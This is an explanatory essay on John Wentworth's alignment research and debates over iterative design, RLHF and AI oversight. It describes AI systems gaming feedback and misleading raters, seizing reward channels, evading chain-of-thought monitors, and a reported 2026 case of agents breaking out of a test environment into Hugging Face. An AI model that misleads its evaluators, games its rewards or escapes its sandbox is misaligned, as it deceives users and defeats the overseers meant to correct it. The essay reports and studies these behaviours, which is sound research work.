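# John Wentworth on why trial and error may not align AI, and on research that avoids the hard parts

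## 2021: The plan to understand agency before engineering alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. If someone asks an AI to make a program pass its tests, an aligned system fixes the program rather than deleting the tests. John Wentworth is an independent alignment researcher who publishes mainly on the online forum LessWrong. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), described his focus as formalizing abstraction, which means finding the mathematics of how a mind gets from physical details to a concept like "tree".

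Researchers often split alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a target for the AI that matches what people want. "Number of nails produced" is a bad target for a nail factory, because the factory can meet it by making useless thumbtacks. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue the chosen target rather than another goal it picked up in training. A program trained on a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level may learn to run right, and then run past a coin placed elsewhere.

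Two techniques come up throughout the debate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. For example, raters compare two answers from a chatbot, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Interpretability means examining a neural network's internals to find out what it represents and computes, for example by locating the neuron that becomes active when a picture contains a tree.

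### The Plan

In December 2021 Wentworth set out his research priorities in *The Plan*, a series of questions and answers. The first step was to resolve the basic confusions about agency, meaning whatever makes a bacterium, a person, a company or a trained network behave as though it had goals. The second was to build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them. He chose this ambitious target because it was the best outcome available. He saw a probably fatal flaw in every easier route except one, which was to have machine learning systems imitate human researchers working on alignment for a very long time. He was glad others were trying it, but doubted that the imitation would be accurate enough before AI became dangerous.

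He used "confusion" to mean that the field did not know which questions to ask, which approximations hold, what it can safely ignore, or how to break the problem into parts. People who launch satellites know all of this about their work, and their knowledge carries over from one mission to the next, but nobody has such knowledge about agency. Unanswered questions include whether an *E. coli* bacterium has a model of its world and, if so, what is in it. Nobody knows what calculation would give a person's values, even with a perfect scan of that person's brain and body and unlimited computing power.

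One objection is that engineers rarely wait for theory. They try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it, and repeat. Wentworth answered that this iterative design loop needs a measure of success. A company that tests endless variations of its website against the wrong metric will not become profitable. Similarly, someone who wants to reach the moon could build gliders and improve their range, but no reasonable number of better gliders would lead to a moon landing. He thought that improving AI on the available measures of alignment would also fail to reach the real goal.

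His critics dispute that last step, and in 2021 he mostly asserted it. The comparison shows that iteration can fail in this way, but whether it does for AI depends on how much people can learn about later systems from today's measurements. He did not argue that point in detail until August 2022, when he listed the ways iteration fails.

He agreed with a subtler objection, that engineering is itself a source of understanding. Failed attempts to build amplifiers gave physicists their first decent understanding of semiconductors. But he thought this changes what one should build. People got from medieval castles to skyscrapers by studying metals and loaded beams under controlled conditions, rather than by stacking stone higher, and they put up the tall building near the end. For alignment, the equivalent is to take one confusing concept, such as abstraction or optimization, and try to build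 anything that handles it reliably. His own project was a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that would measure which concepts fit a given environment. He expected most of the work to be getting theory to function in practice, and expected this to become much easier after the first few successes, as it did after the first working transistor.

Wentworth wanted experiments to investigate mechanisms, because he expected AI systems to change. For example, one could train many networks, compute a score for how modular each one is (how cleanly it divides into parts) and fit a curve to the results. The curve would probably hold only for networks like those in the sample. With an explanation of why training produces modular networks, engineers would know which conditions matter and could redo the argument for a new kind of network.

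The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had been making slow progress on the theory of agency for years. Wentworth thought it had asked somewhat the wrong questions, because its researchers wanted to design an AI with particular guarantees, while he wanted to understand agents in general. For example, MIRI framed the problem of agents that copy themselves in terms of proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth saw the problem as a starting model of evolution, in which researchers could allow small copying errors, work out what follows, and compare the result with real organisms. He expected the general theory to be more useful and also easier to find, since biology and economics are full of agents to check it against. He still rated MIRI the best organization at this kind of work.

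*The Plan* also contains forecasts precise enough to score:

- Wentworth gave the plan "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", that is, before artificial general intelligence (AGI) kills everyone.
- His median estimate for the arrival of AGI was "maybe 10-15 years", or roughly 2031 to 2036. He called it a gut estimate.
- He expected the field to acquire a workable paradigm, with a general roadmap and a set of tools, in about five years, so around the end of 2026.
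- He would change strategy substantially only once AGI was 18 to 24 months away. He thought that assembling something from the best understanding available would take under 12 months, and added a margin.

Wentworth qualified the third forecast by writing that, at the very least, he himself would have a workable paradigm, whether or not anyone else adopted it. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he disclosed a shorter private estimate of about eight years for the whole plan, with three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice.

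### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth put abstraction first on his roadmap because of a conjecture he had set out earlier in 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A natural abstraction is a high-level concept that many different minds would form from the same environment. The hypothesis is that most everyday concepts are natural abstractions.

The standard example is a gas in a sealed box, which Wentworth explains most clearly in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Any real observer is slightly unsure of the molecules' starting velocities, and each collision multiplies the uncertainty. If the factor were ten, an error in the twelfth decimal place would reach the first digits after about a dozen collisions. The observer's detailed knowledge very soon becomes worthless for prediction. But collisions do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume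 of the box. From those three quantities the observer can work out the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the proportion of molecules at each speed, and no realistic observer can do better.

Writing down the exact state of a litre of air would take on the order of 10²³ numbers, but three numbers capture everything that remains useful for prediction. Because this is a fact about the gas, a human physicist, an alien and a superintelligence would all arrive at the same summary, however differently their minds work. Only a being with perfect knowledge of the starting state could predict better. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator* emphasizes that, as time passes, every large-scale prediction except those about conserved quantities becomes sensitive to ever less significant digits of the initial conditions.

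The general version replaces "later" with "far away". Let X be the full state of some chunk of the world and Y the state of something distant. A summary f(X) is a good abstraction if it is much smaller than X and

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so that someone who knows the summary gains nothing about Y from the remaining detail. For a gear in a gearbox, f(X) is one number, the angle of rotation. For a resistor it is the rule relating voltage to current. Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims: most physical systems have such small summaries, the summaries match the concepts in human thought and language, and a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same ones. The first two are empirical. He hoped to prove theorems about the third. In 2021, by his own account, the tools for testing any of this did not exist, and he planned to spend at least six months building them with money from the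 Long-Term Future Fund.

Gas is about the easiest case because physics supplies the list of conserved quantities, but nobody has such a list for trees. In his earlier post *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that the exact positions of a tree's molecules make no usable difference to a distant observer, because random motion in the air between tree and observer drowns out the signal. He also pointed to evidence from machine learning that networks with different designs, trained on different data to predict rather than to name things, often represent "tree" simply, as one neuron or one direction in the network's activity. That supports convergence for visible objects.

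Human values are a harder case than the gas example. In a 2024 comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised to find recognizable thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected much larger differences in concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them, such as "easy to understand", which depends on who is doing the understanding. He put human values in the same group. The gas example doesn't address this objection, because everything in it lies outside the observer. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically right and accepted that if natural abstraction fails, a 99% probability of doom is reasonable.

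### One obstacle on many routes

Even someone unsure of the hypothesis might want to find out whether it is true, because quite different approaches to alignment have the same gap in understanding.

To be confident that a trained network contains no hidden agent, one needs a rule for which parts of the network count as a thing. Wentworth ran into the same difficulty with bacteria, when he wanted a procedure for detecting whether anything in a low-level physical simulation is copying itself. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he guessed that about 80% of that problem is defining what makes one thing a copy of another, given that no two are identical atom for atom.

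Interpretability requires translating a network's concepts into human ones in a way that holds in unfamiliar situations. A researcher who labels a neuron "tree" is guessing that the neuron is a meaningful piece of the network and that it tracks what readers understand by "tree". A theory of abstraction would give grounds for both guesses.

Another problem is specifying what people value. People care about trees and other people, and hardly anyone has preferences about quantum fields. The tree in someone's preferences is part of that person's mental model, but someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that it is. Giving an AI that goal requires connecting the tree in the person's model to the real tree, and no general method for doing so exists.

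Wentworth concluded from this that an obstacle blocking many of the paths a planner can think of probably also blocks some the planner has not thought of, including the one events will actually take. Looking for such obstacles is a sensible way to choose a problem under uncertainty, but it does not guarantee that the problem can be solved in time. A researcher who has spent years on abstraction may also be quicker than others to see it in every problem.

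### Why the hypothesis is not enough

If AI systems do learn human concepts unaided, the concept of what people want would already be inside the network, and ordinary training would only have to select it. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave alignment about a 10% chance of happening this way. He put 70% on a broad class of systems developing a simple internal representation of human values. Given that, he put 10–20% on further training with human feedback making the system pursue those values, for a combined 7–14%. He halved the estimate for the long term, in which AI systems design their successors.

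The low number comes from the second step. Feedback is only a proxy for what people want. The hope is that a system with little data will predict the feedback using the concept of human values it already has. For this to work, the data must be good enough to point towards values but too poor to reveal how the feedback was produced. There may be no data that meets both conditions. With enough data, a system scores better by modelling the raters, including their mistakes. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth quoted Yudkowsky's explanation that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model can learn such errors, whereas random ones would average out.

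Why should a somewhat mistaken target be dangerous? Wentworth and the researcher Eli Tyre went through this in a 2023 dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Wentworth granted that a target which is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm, and one can prove it. Let U be what people want and V the ratings, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε. If v is the outcome with the highest rating and u the outcome that people would most want, then

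U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε.

Optimizing the ratings loses at most 2ε. That guarantee fails if, in some situations, ratings differ completely from what people want, and Wentworth thinks there are many such situations. He began with mild examples, such as a day at a theme park. Queues may take up 95% of the day but perhaps 30% of the memory of it, so a rating given afterwards misjudges the day.

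Wentworth argues that during training, a system that pursues its concept of "whatever gets a high rating" earns more reward than one that pursues its concept of human happiness, because the two concepts differ in all these everyday ways and only the ratings count. After training, a capable system acts on the ratings concept with many more options, such as seizing the software that records the ratings. He does not regard this as the usual contrast between outer and inner alignment, because both concepts are inside the AI.

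Tyre objected that training would punish anything like seizing the raters. Wentworth replied that a system that understands its training would avoid doing this in a simulation, because the real raters outside would mark it down, but that the same reasoning would favour seizing the real raters once they were within reach. Tyre still felt that a system punished every time it threatened someone's bodily autonomy should end up with some lasting aversion to doing so, though he wondered whether this intuition would hold in the limit. They disagreed about how far a system generalizes. For Tyre to be right, it has to generalize from "stabbing is bad" and "shooting is bad" to "harming people is bad", but stop before "whatever the raters mark down is bad". Wentworth gave a reason to expect the system to learn the last rule, which is that reward favours it wherever the two rules differ, but he did not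 show that training always produces it.

*Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* broadly agrees with Wentworth's 10% as a starting estimate, but raises it to about 30% in light of later advances in AI. Both figures are personal judgements, not experimental results.

The premise about errors has held up better than the numbers. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) found in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* that people's feedback reflects what they believe about how an environment works as well as what they want from it, and that standard methods can mistake a false belief for a preference. Similar faults appear in reward models, which learn to score outputs in place of human raters. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) presents a method in which one language model proposes possible biases from sampled answers and their scores,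 the researchers measure how strongly the reward model favours each, and another language model refines the candidates. The method is meant to let developers find and fix such faults before they train anything on the scores. This applies the design loop to the problem Wentworth raised, and it can remove the errors that a person or model notices.

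## August 2022: The argument that trial and error fails where it matters most

In August 2022 Wentworth published *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, in which he explained how iterative design might fail for AI and what researchers should do about it. By "worlds" he meant the different ways the future could go, given that nobody knows how hard alignment is. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

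1. People are good at iterative design. If they can see a problem in an AI system and try again, they can probably fix it, or at least avoid making it worse.
2. So in worlds where iterative design works for alignment, humanity probably survives.
3. So the worlds in which AI kills everyone are generally worlds in which the design loop fails for some reason.
4. Conclusion: anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should mostly work on worlds where the loop fails.

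### How the loop can fail

Readers in 2022 already knew of two ways trial and error can fail. One is a sudden jump in capabilities. The first system past the jump has to be right on the first try, because tests on weaker systems provide little information about it. Wentworth agreed with a commenter that the speed matters less than whether the damage is irreversible, because even if AI improves slowly, competing companies may get only a few attempts before one causes permanent damage.

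The other is deception. A system with its own goals behaves well so that its developers will not correct it, and they learn nothing from watching it. Wentworth considered these two failures the most obviously dangerous, but he thought others were more robust because they could happen even with gradual progress and an AI that has no plan to deceive anyone.

His simplest example is a software executive who worries about bugs and pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they can also stop the software from reporting errors. The dashboard then improves while customers have the same trouble as before, and over time the product probably gets worse because nobody can see what to fix.

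Wentworth thought RLHF works the same way. Raters mark an answer down when they notice a mistake, so training removes the mistakes they notice and favours the ones they miss. For example, if raters catch wrong dates but rarely look up citations, a model loses marks for a wrong date but not for an invented citation. This can happen with quite weak models, because people consistently overlook some kinds of mistake. He called RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it was the only alignment strategy he knew of that makes problems harder to see. He accepted that it fixes some problems in the short term, but he feared that the remaining ones would give no warning before a catastrophe. More generally, he thought one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail was for a company to see problems in advance and train its AI until nobody could see them any more.

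One objection is that this argument proves too much, because real organizations routinely reward people for hiding problems and humanity has survived. Wentworth replied that large organizations do hide problems at every level, and that the public often finds out only after a disaster. He thought humanity had survived because it is hard to wipe out a species with twentieth-century capabilities. One commenter thought instead that badly run organizations usually collapse before they can do that much harm, because customers leave, voters choose another government, courts step in, and members join healthier organizations. If the commenter is right, the question for AI is whether people could still replace a failing system once it is more capable than they are, which neither explanation settles.

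In other cases nobody hides anything, but people do not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works, and the owner shares it online without ever thinking to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. If asked, the model would have truthfully answered yes, but the request for a design did not call for that information.

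Wentworth argued that if an AI told people which questions to ask, they might not be able to judge its advice. He imagined a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder, which looks to the lord like a strange ritual with dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets the enemy see from afar. The lord lacks the background knowledge to tell which is right, even if the two debate in front of him. He could mix some powder to find out, but he would then be making explosives by following instructions he does not understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust. Choosing experts is difficult for the same reason, since someone who knows little about software cannot easily tell good engineers from bad ones.

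Some harms are also too slow for testing to reveal. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades, on a large scale, to show that the lead was harming people. Wentworth suggested that something similar could make humanity much more stupid or aggressive without anyone noticing, making a more visible catastrophe possible. A commenter objected that the inventors of leaded petrol knew it was harmful and sold it for profit. If so, the example is partly one of people failing to act on a problem they had already seen.

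Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, described the failure that Wentworth considered most fundamental. Someone can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different arguments and seeing which ones work, but cannot use this method to help him find out whether Alice deserves his vote, because there is no quick way to measure whether he reached the right answer. Similarly, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and it can lower reported crime by discouraging reports. Christiano expected people to keep up with such problems for a while by improving the measures, then fall behind as the systems became too complex. Wentworth drew the stronger conclusion that trial and error will not be enough for alignment, because working out what people want is part of the problem, whereas in most fields they already know.

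### What follows for research priorities

Even if all these failures are real, the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Suppose, for example, that iteration works in 60% of worlds, where the risk of extinction is 5%, and fails in the other 40%, where the risk is 50%. The first group contributes 3 percentage points to the total risk and the second contributes 20. Premise 3 is true here, since 20 of the 23 points come from worlds where iteration fails.

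Now suppose a researcher can remove a fifth of the risk in the first group, or a fiftieth of the risk in the second:

0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, and 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points.

The researcher does more good by working on the smaller risk. Work on the larger risk would have to remove at least 3% of that risk to do as much good. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the hard problems are tractable enough to be worth the effort. Engineers have usually made progress by iterating, so there is some reason to expect slower progress where they can't iterate.

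Wentworth's best answer, which he gave in the comments, is that companies would do this iteration anyway, so an alignment researcher who helps with it adds little. Customers complain, engineers file bugs, and companies train the faults away because they want to sell a product. In the invented example, if companies would have achieved more than a third of the 0.6 points without the researcher, the researcher would add more by working on the hard problems. But whether companies will fix the faults on their own has to be checked for each kind of problem.

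Another objection is that iteration can partly succeed. Suppose feedback training removes eight of a system's ten serious faults and conceals the other two. Whether people are better off depends on how dangerous those two are and whether some other test would find them. Humanity might survive only because researchers improve RLHF before the most capable systems arrive, or find its failures early enough to develop something better.

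Wentworth replied that such worlds are rare enough to ignore. He thought it would take an odd accident for ordinary commercial iteration to fall short and the extra iteration from RLHF research to be just enough. He also put the probability that relying on iteration fails to align AGI close to 1, but had made the argument about the two kinds of world because it required fewer assumptions. Readers have little reason to accept that these in-between worlds are rare enough to ignore unless they share his near-certainty, in which case they hardly need the argument.

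In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he restated the claim in a way that is easier to accept. He argued that if people did not notice a problem in the first ten rounds, they probably will not notice it in the next ten, so nearly all the difference a researcher can make comes from problems that standard iteration handles badly. Researchers can work on these problems by iterating on another system to learn about the real one, or by finding new ways to detect problems, which Wentworth called turning "un-iterables into iterables". By this standard, a good deal of experimental work is useful. Researchers can still disagree about whether a given method reveals hidden problems, and experiments can help to answer that.

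### Evidence on feedback training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether RLHF hides errors. The researchers tested small language models from 2023 and 2024 on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

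In the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgements of arguments about passages like these. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because the students mostly wrote a few simple tests. The last two columns show the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

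| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed every test the students thought of. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models were more often correct and misled people far less often. So the damage came from the gap between the reward and the truth rather than from reinforcement learning itself. They also tried a detector that works almost perfectly on flaws researchers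 deliberately train into a model, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this apparent laboratory version of the software executive's dashboard and found serious faults in the reading task, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not distinguish a true argument from a merely plausible one. The model in training was given only the opening of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer, so it could learn only to be persuasive, not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original set-up, their model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

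They then repeated the version with the general reward model, giving both models the whole passage. They also used a newer language model, asked it to reason before answering, and marked which of its quotations came from the text. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This does not quite fit their summary, which attributes the original effect entirely to the missing text, because accuracy stopped falling while the text was still missing. Their measure also would not detect a model that became more persuasive without becoming less accurate, which is roughly what the first study reported.

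The original researchers defended the design in the forum version of the critique. They wrote that real raters often have no time to read long sources, that many companies cut texts short to save computing power, and that the study had never rewarded deception itself. Their description fits some raters, but the paper did not mention that the reward model lacked the passage. Nobody has repeated the human part of the study with the faults corrected. The critique weakens the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if their objections explained most of that effect.

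Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than Wentworth's. Training on ratings seems to teach persuasion when the judge cannot check the answer, but it can teach accuracy otherwise. Today's developers can often give the judge the relevant text. Wentworth is mainly worried about systems whose work no person can check, and the faulty experiment may be the better guide to those. Chandna and colleagues did not dispute that optimizing for feedback creates incentives to mislead, and wrote that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

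Other experiments give mixed results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after consulting a shopping assistant. After RLHF, true but misleading statements did more harm, vague wording did less, and empty rhetoric made no significant difference. *RLHS* (2025) tested a possible remedy, collecting ratings after simulating the outcome of the advice. Models trained on immediate ratings scored slightly higher on immediate satisfaction, while models trained with hindsight did better on tests outside the shopping domain. A shopper may like an assistant that promises a feature the product lacks, then think worse of it when the product arrives. Hindsight reveals that error, so the method counts as useful work by Wentworth's 2023 standard. It will not help with harms that the simulation does not show and the rater cannot recognize.

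### Whether careful iteration could work

In October 2025 the alignment researcher Max Harms published *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* in reply to Wentworth. He imagined an extremely cautious team that already has a fairly powerful AI, mostly under control, which accepts correction and shutdown in situations like those it was trained on. The team tries to improve the AI step by step until the AI accepts correction in every situation. Harms and Wentworth agreed that this would probably fail, but disagreed about whether anyone can know that it will.

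Harms reduced the ways of failing to three and guessed the chance that each would ruin the project: 25% for a capability jump, 50% for deception and 70% for confusion about the goal. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

He described this as thinking out loud. If the three dangers tend to occur together, the chance of success could be as high as 30% under the same guesses. Both figures are far too low to justify building such a system, but well above zero.

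Harms hoped, in part, that an AI trained this way would search its own mind for hidden schemes and report them. Wentworth answered that training rewards reports that sound as if they came from such a search, and that faking the search may be easier than doing it. Harms compared the AI to a student learning algebra. A teacher cannot see understanding directly, but can set harder questions, check for hidden devices, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth replied that, in practice, people who measure something easy in order to learn about something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the measurement.

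That is a much stronger claim than his examples support. The executive's dashboard became misleading because the company paid people to improve its numbers. Developers can keep some tests out of training, and then nothing pushes the AI to look good on those tests in particular.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026, develops this point. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the argument applies to any imperfect sign of good behaviour. The essay accepts Wentworth's premise that training against such a sign partly rewards misbehaviour that the sign misses. It concludes that developers should use some signs for training and reserve others for evaluation, choosing signs that are unlikely to fail in the same cases.

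The essay illustrates this with a toy example by Matt MacDermott. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are aligned, and a test gives the right verdict 90% of the time. If the developers train against the test and the models learn to get round it, all 100 pass, and a model that passes has only a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developers use the test only to discard models, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. A second test of the same quality would raise this to 90% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's.

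Wentworth could reasonably dispute that last condition. If the people who write the tests all overlook the same question, as with the fusion generator, a hundred tests may do no better than one. The essay counters that current training works moderately well, and that faults left over from imperfect signs are more likely to be small and visible by other means than to be catastrophic. The toy example cannot settle this judgement about future systems.

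A failure in July 2026 gives some support to each side. OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws.

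The break-in supports Wentworth's argument because trial and error failed at the step of seeing what goes wrong, in a leading company with every reason to look. People corrected nothing until an outsider had been harmed, and with a more capable system the first harm might be irreversible. The break-in also supports his critics, because warning signs had been there for weeks, and better attention to visible problems might have prevented it without any new theory. People also survived to learn from having missed those signs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

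## 2022 to 2024: The charge that most alignment research avoids the hard parts

In 2022 and 2023 Wentworth reviewed the popular alternatives to his own plan in a series of posts called "Why Not Just...". Most of them would have AI do the difficult part, and he usually objected that the same difficulty reappears elsewhere. He wrote some of the posts as deliberately one-sided rants and said that his considered opinions were usually kinder.

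### Using one AI to watch another

Some plans have one AI check another's work, or have two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Wentworth compared them to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He thought Tokyo's mayor should refuse such a plan even if the researchers proposing it could answer every objection the mayor thought of, because something unforeseen always goes wrong and the plan leaves no way to recover. People use an AI overseer because they can't see the problems themselves, so if the overseer misses one, nobody else is likely to notice.

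Commenters pointed out that engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts all the time, as when storage software keeps three copies of a file in case one gets corrupted. Wentworth answered that engineers have a mathematical theory of such errors, which lets them calculate how many a given code can detect and correct, and that alignment has no such theory.

Another commenter replied that nobody proposes to start with Godzilla. The mayor starts with an ordinary policeman, who trains a slightly stronger one, and so on, until one who is still trustworthy reports that he does not know how to make the next one safe. Wentworth thought a chain of a hundred links would give the plan a hundred chances to fail. The commenter suggested using many interlocking chains, so that the city could survive a broken link.

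Suppose each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong. A single chain then holds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If two overseers check each step, and a step fails only when both overseers fail, the chance of failure per step falls to 0.01% and the chain holds 99% of the time, provided the overseers fail independently. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 37%. There are plenty of reasons to expect two models trained by the same company on similar data to make the same mistakes.

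Oversight could also fail even if the overseer reads the AI's thoughts perfectly. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), Wentworth used the example of the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building things nearby and probably not thinking about it much. An AI that changes the environment on a large scale might kill people in the same way, and an overseer looking for hostile thoughts would find none. The overseer would have to work out for itself what the AI's plan would lead to.

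Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that people will be watching for an AI that tries to take power, so one that succeeds has most likely thought about how to escape notice. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, added that the easiest plans, such as asking people for more resources, would give a misaligned AI away. He argued that if it chooses harder plans that don't give it away, human reactions must have influenced either its reasoning or its training, and an overseer could hope to spot that. Wentworth thought that even a mildly superhuman AI could mostly ignore human resistance, as a well-connected lobbyist can ignore a small protest. Shah was more sympathetic to this view when applied to an AI already running on computers that nobody oversees.

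### Splitting the problem, or imitating the researchers

Another plan is to break a hard problem into small pieces. A person with only a few minutes to think passes sub-questions to assistants, who pass smaller ones to their own assistants. In practice, each assistant would be a copy of a model that imitates a person. Wentworth called this an infinite bureaucracy and thought anyone who had worked at a sizeable company would expect it to fail.

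Wentworth's main experimental evidence came from the research organization Ought, which gave people a mathematical programming puzzle. Each person worked on it for about five minutes, then left notes for the next. A participant told him that people spent their turns catching up and repeating earlier work, until someone, usually the same person each time, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in five minutes. Wentworth also compared this to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve working with a lawyer who knows contract law. He would expect an owner who knows the law to write a much better contract than the two of them together, even though people have had good reason for centuries to make such collaboration work.

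Shah had predicted that the relay would go badly, but he would have been much more optimistic if each person had had 30 minutes. He also noted that a developer has to teach a working procedure to a model only once, while a company has to teach it to every employee. Wentworth accepted this point, and thought supporters should be testing such procedures on people. Wei Dai, another participant, argued that economists blame much of the waste in organizations on people wanting different things, a problem that copies of one model might not have. Wentworth replied that sharing information is hard even among people with the same goal, and that in a very large tree, the most striking messages would travel furthest, whether or not they were true.

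Wentworth agreed that production lines and competitive markets split some problems well, but he objected that a general plan for alignment needs every sub-problem to split, and a single one that doesn't can stop the plan. This is a reason not to rely on the method for everything, though it can still be used for tasks that do split.

In 2021, Wentworth had seen a probably fatal flaw in every easier route he considered except imitating alignment researchers. He explained the limits of that route in *Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close* (2022). Suppose someone asks a language model for a post that Wentworth will write in 2050. To be useful, the model has to predict ideas that nobody has had yet. But if it predicts too well, it may predict that AI will have taken over by then, and write what such an AI would publish under Wentworth's name.

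The developer could instead ask the model about a world where AI has not taken over. Wentworth measured the strength of this request in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. If the model assigns a 1 in 32 chance to humanity avoiding a takeover, the request needs log₂ 32 = 5 bits. If it assigns a one in a million chance, the request needs about 20 bits, and the most likely worlds without an AI takeover may be ones where an asteroid or a nuclear war came first and nobody is writing alignment research. So imitation helps most when researchers are already close to a solution.

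One commenter suggested simulating the same short period repeatedly, each time giving the researcher a written record of the earlier work, so that the model never has to predict the distant future. Wentworth thought that if human-level AI arrived the next month, asking it for alignment research from the near future would be exactly the right thing to do, though he didn't expect it to work.

### The client who cannot judge the expert

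Wentworth makes his most general argument against handing the work to AI in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client still concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position, and that their ignorance would hold the work back more than any lack of ability in the AI.

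In his main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model was trained only to continue text from the internet, so it produces whatever would likely follow that question online. A team with interpretability tools correctly reports that the model is not trying to deceive anyone. The team's manager then trusts the answer, although it has nothing to do with what will happen. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

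A client like this also has trouble finding an expert. Someone with no taste in design can't pick a good designer by looking at portfolios, and a rater who can't tell expert writing on alignment from confident nonsense will train a model to produce either. Worst of all, the client doesn't know anything has gone wrong, so the design loop can't correct the mistake.

Better interfaces can prevent some mistakes. Wentworth retold the story of a bomber whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps. The mistakes stopped when someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But the designer had to know which mistake to prevent. Wentworth therefore advised anyone who hopes to outsource alignment to study its hardest parts first. He didn't expect anyone to understand them fully in time, but he thought a client who knows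 somewhat more would usually catch somewhat more errors.

A LessWrong reviewer answered that checking an idea is easier than inventing it, as when students follow proofs they could never have found. If this weren't broadly true, someone who had solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer thought a cautious team could get some value from an AI's proposals by moving one step at a time, with strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A reckless company, in the reviewer's view, would end up like the client in the sketch. The reviewer also saw a difficulty in training an AI to explain itself clearly, because people can test its explanations on familiar subjects but can't reliably test whether the habit carries over to alignment research.

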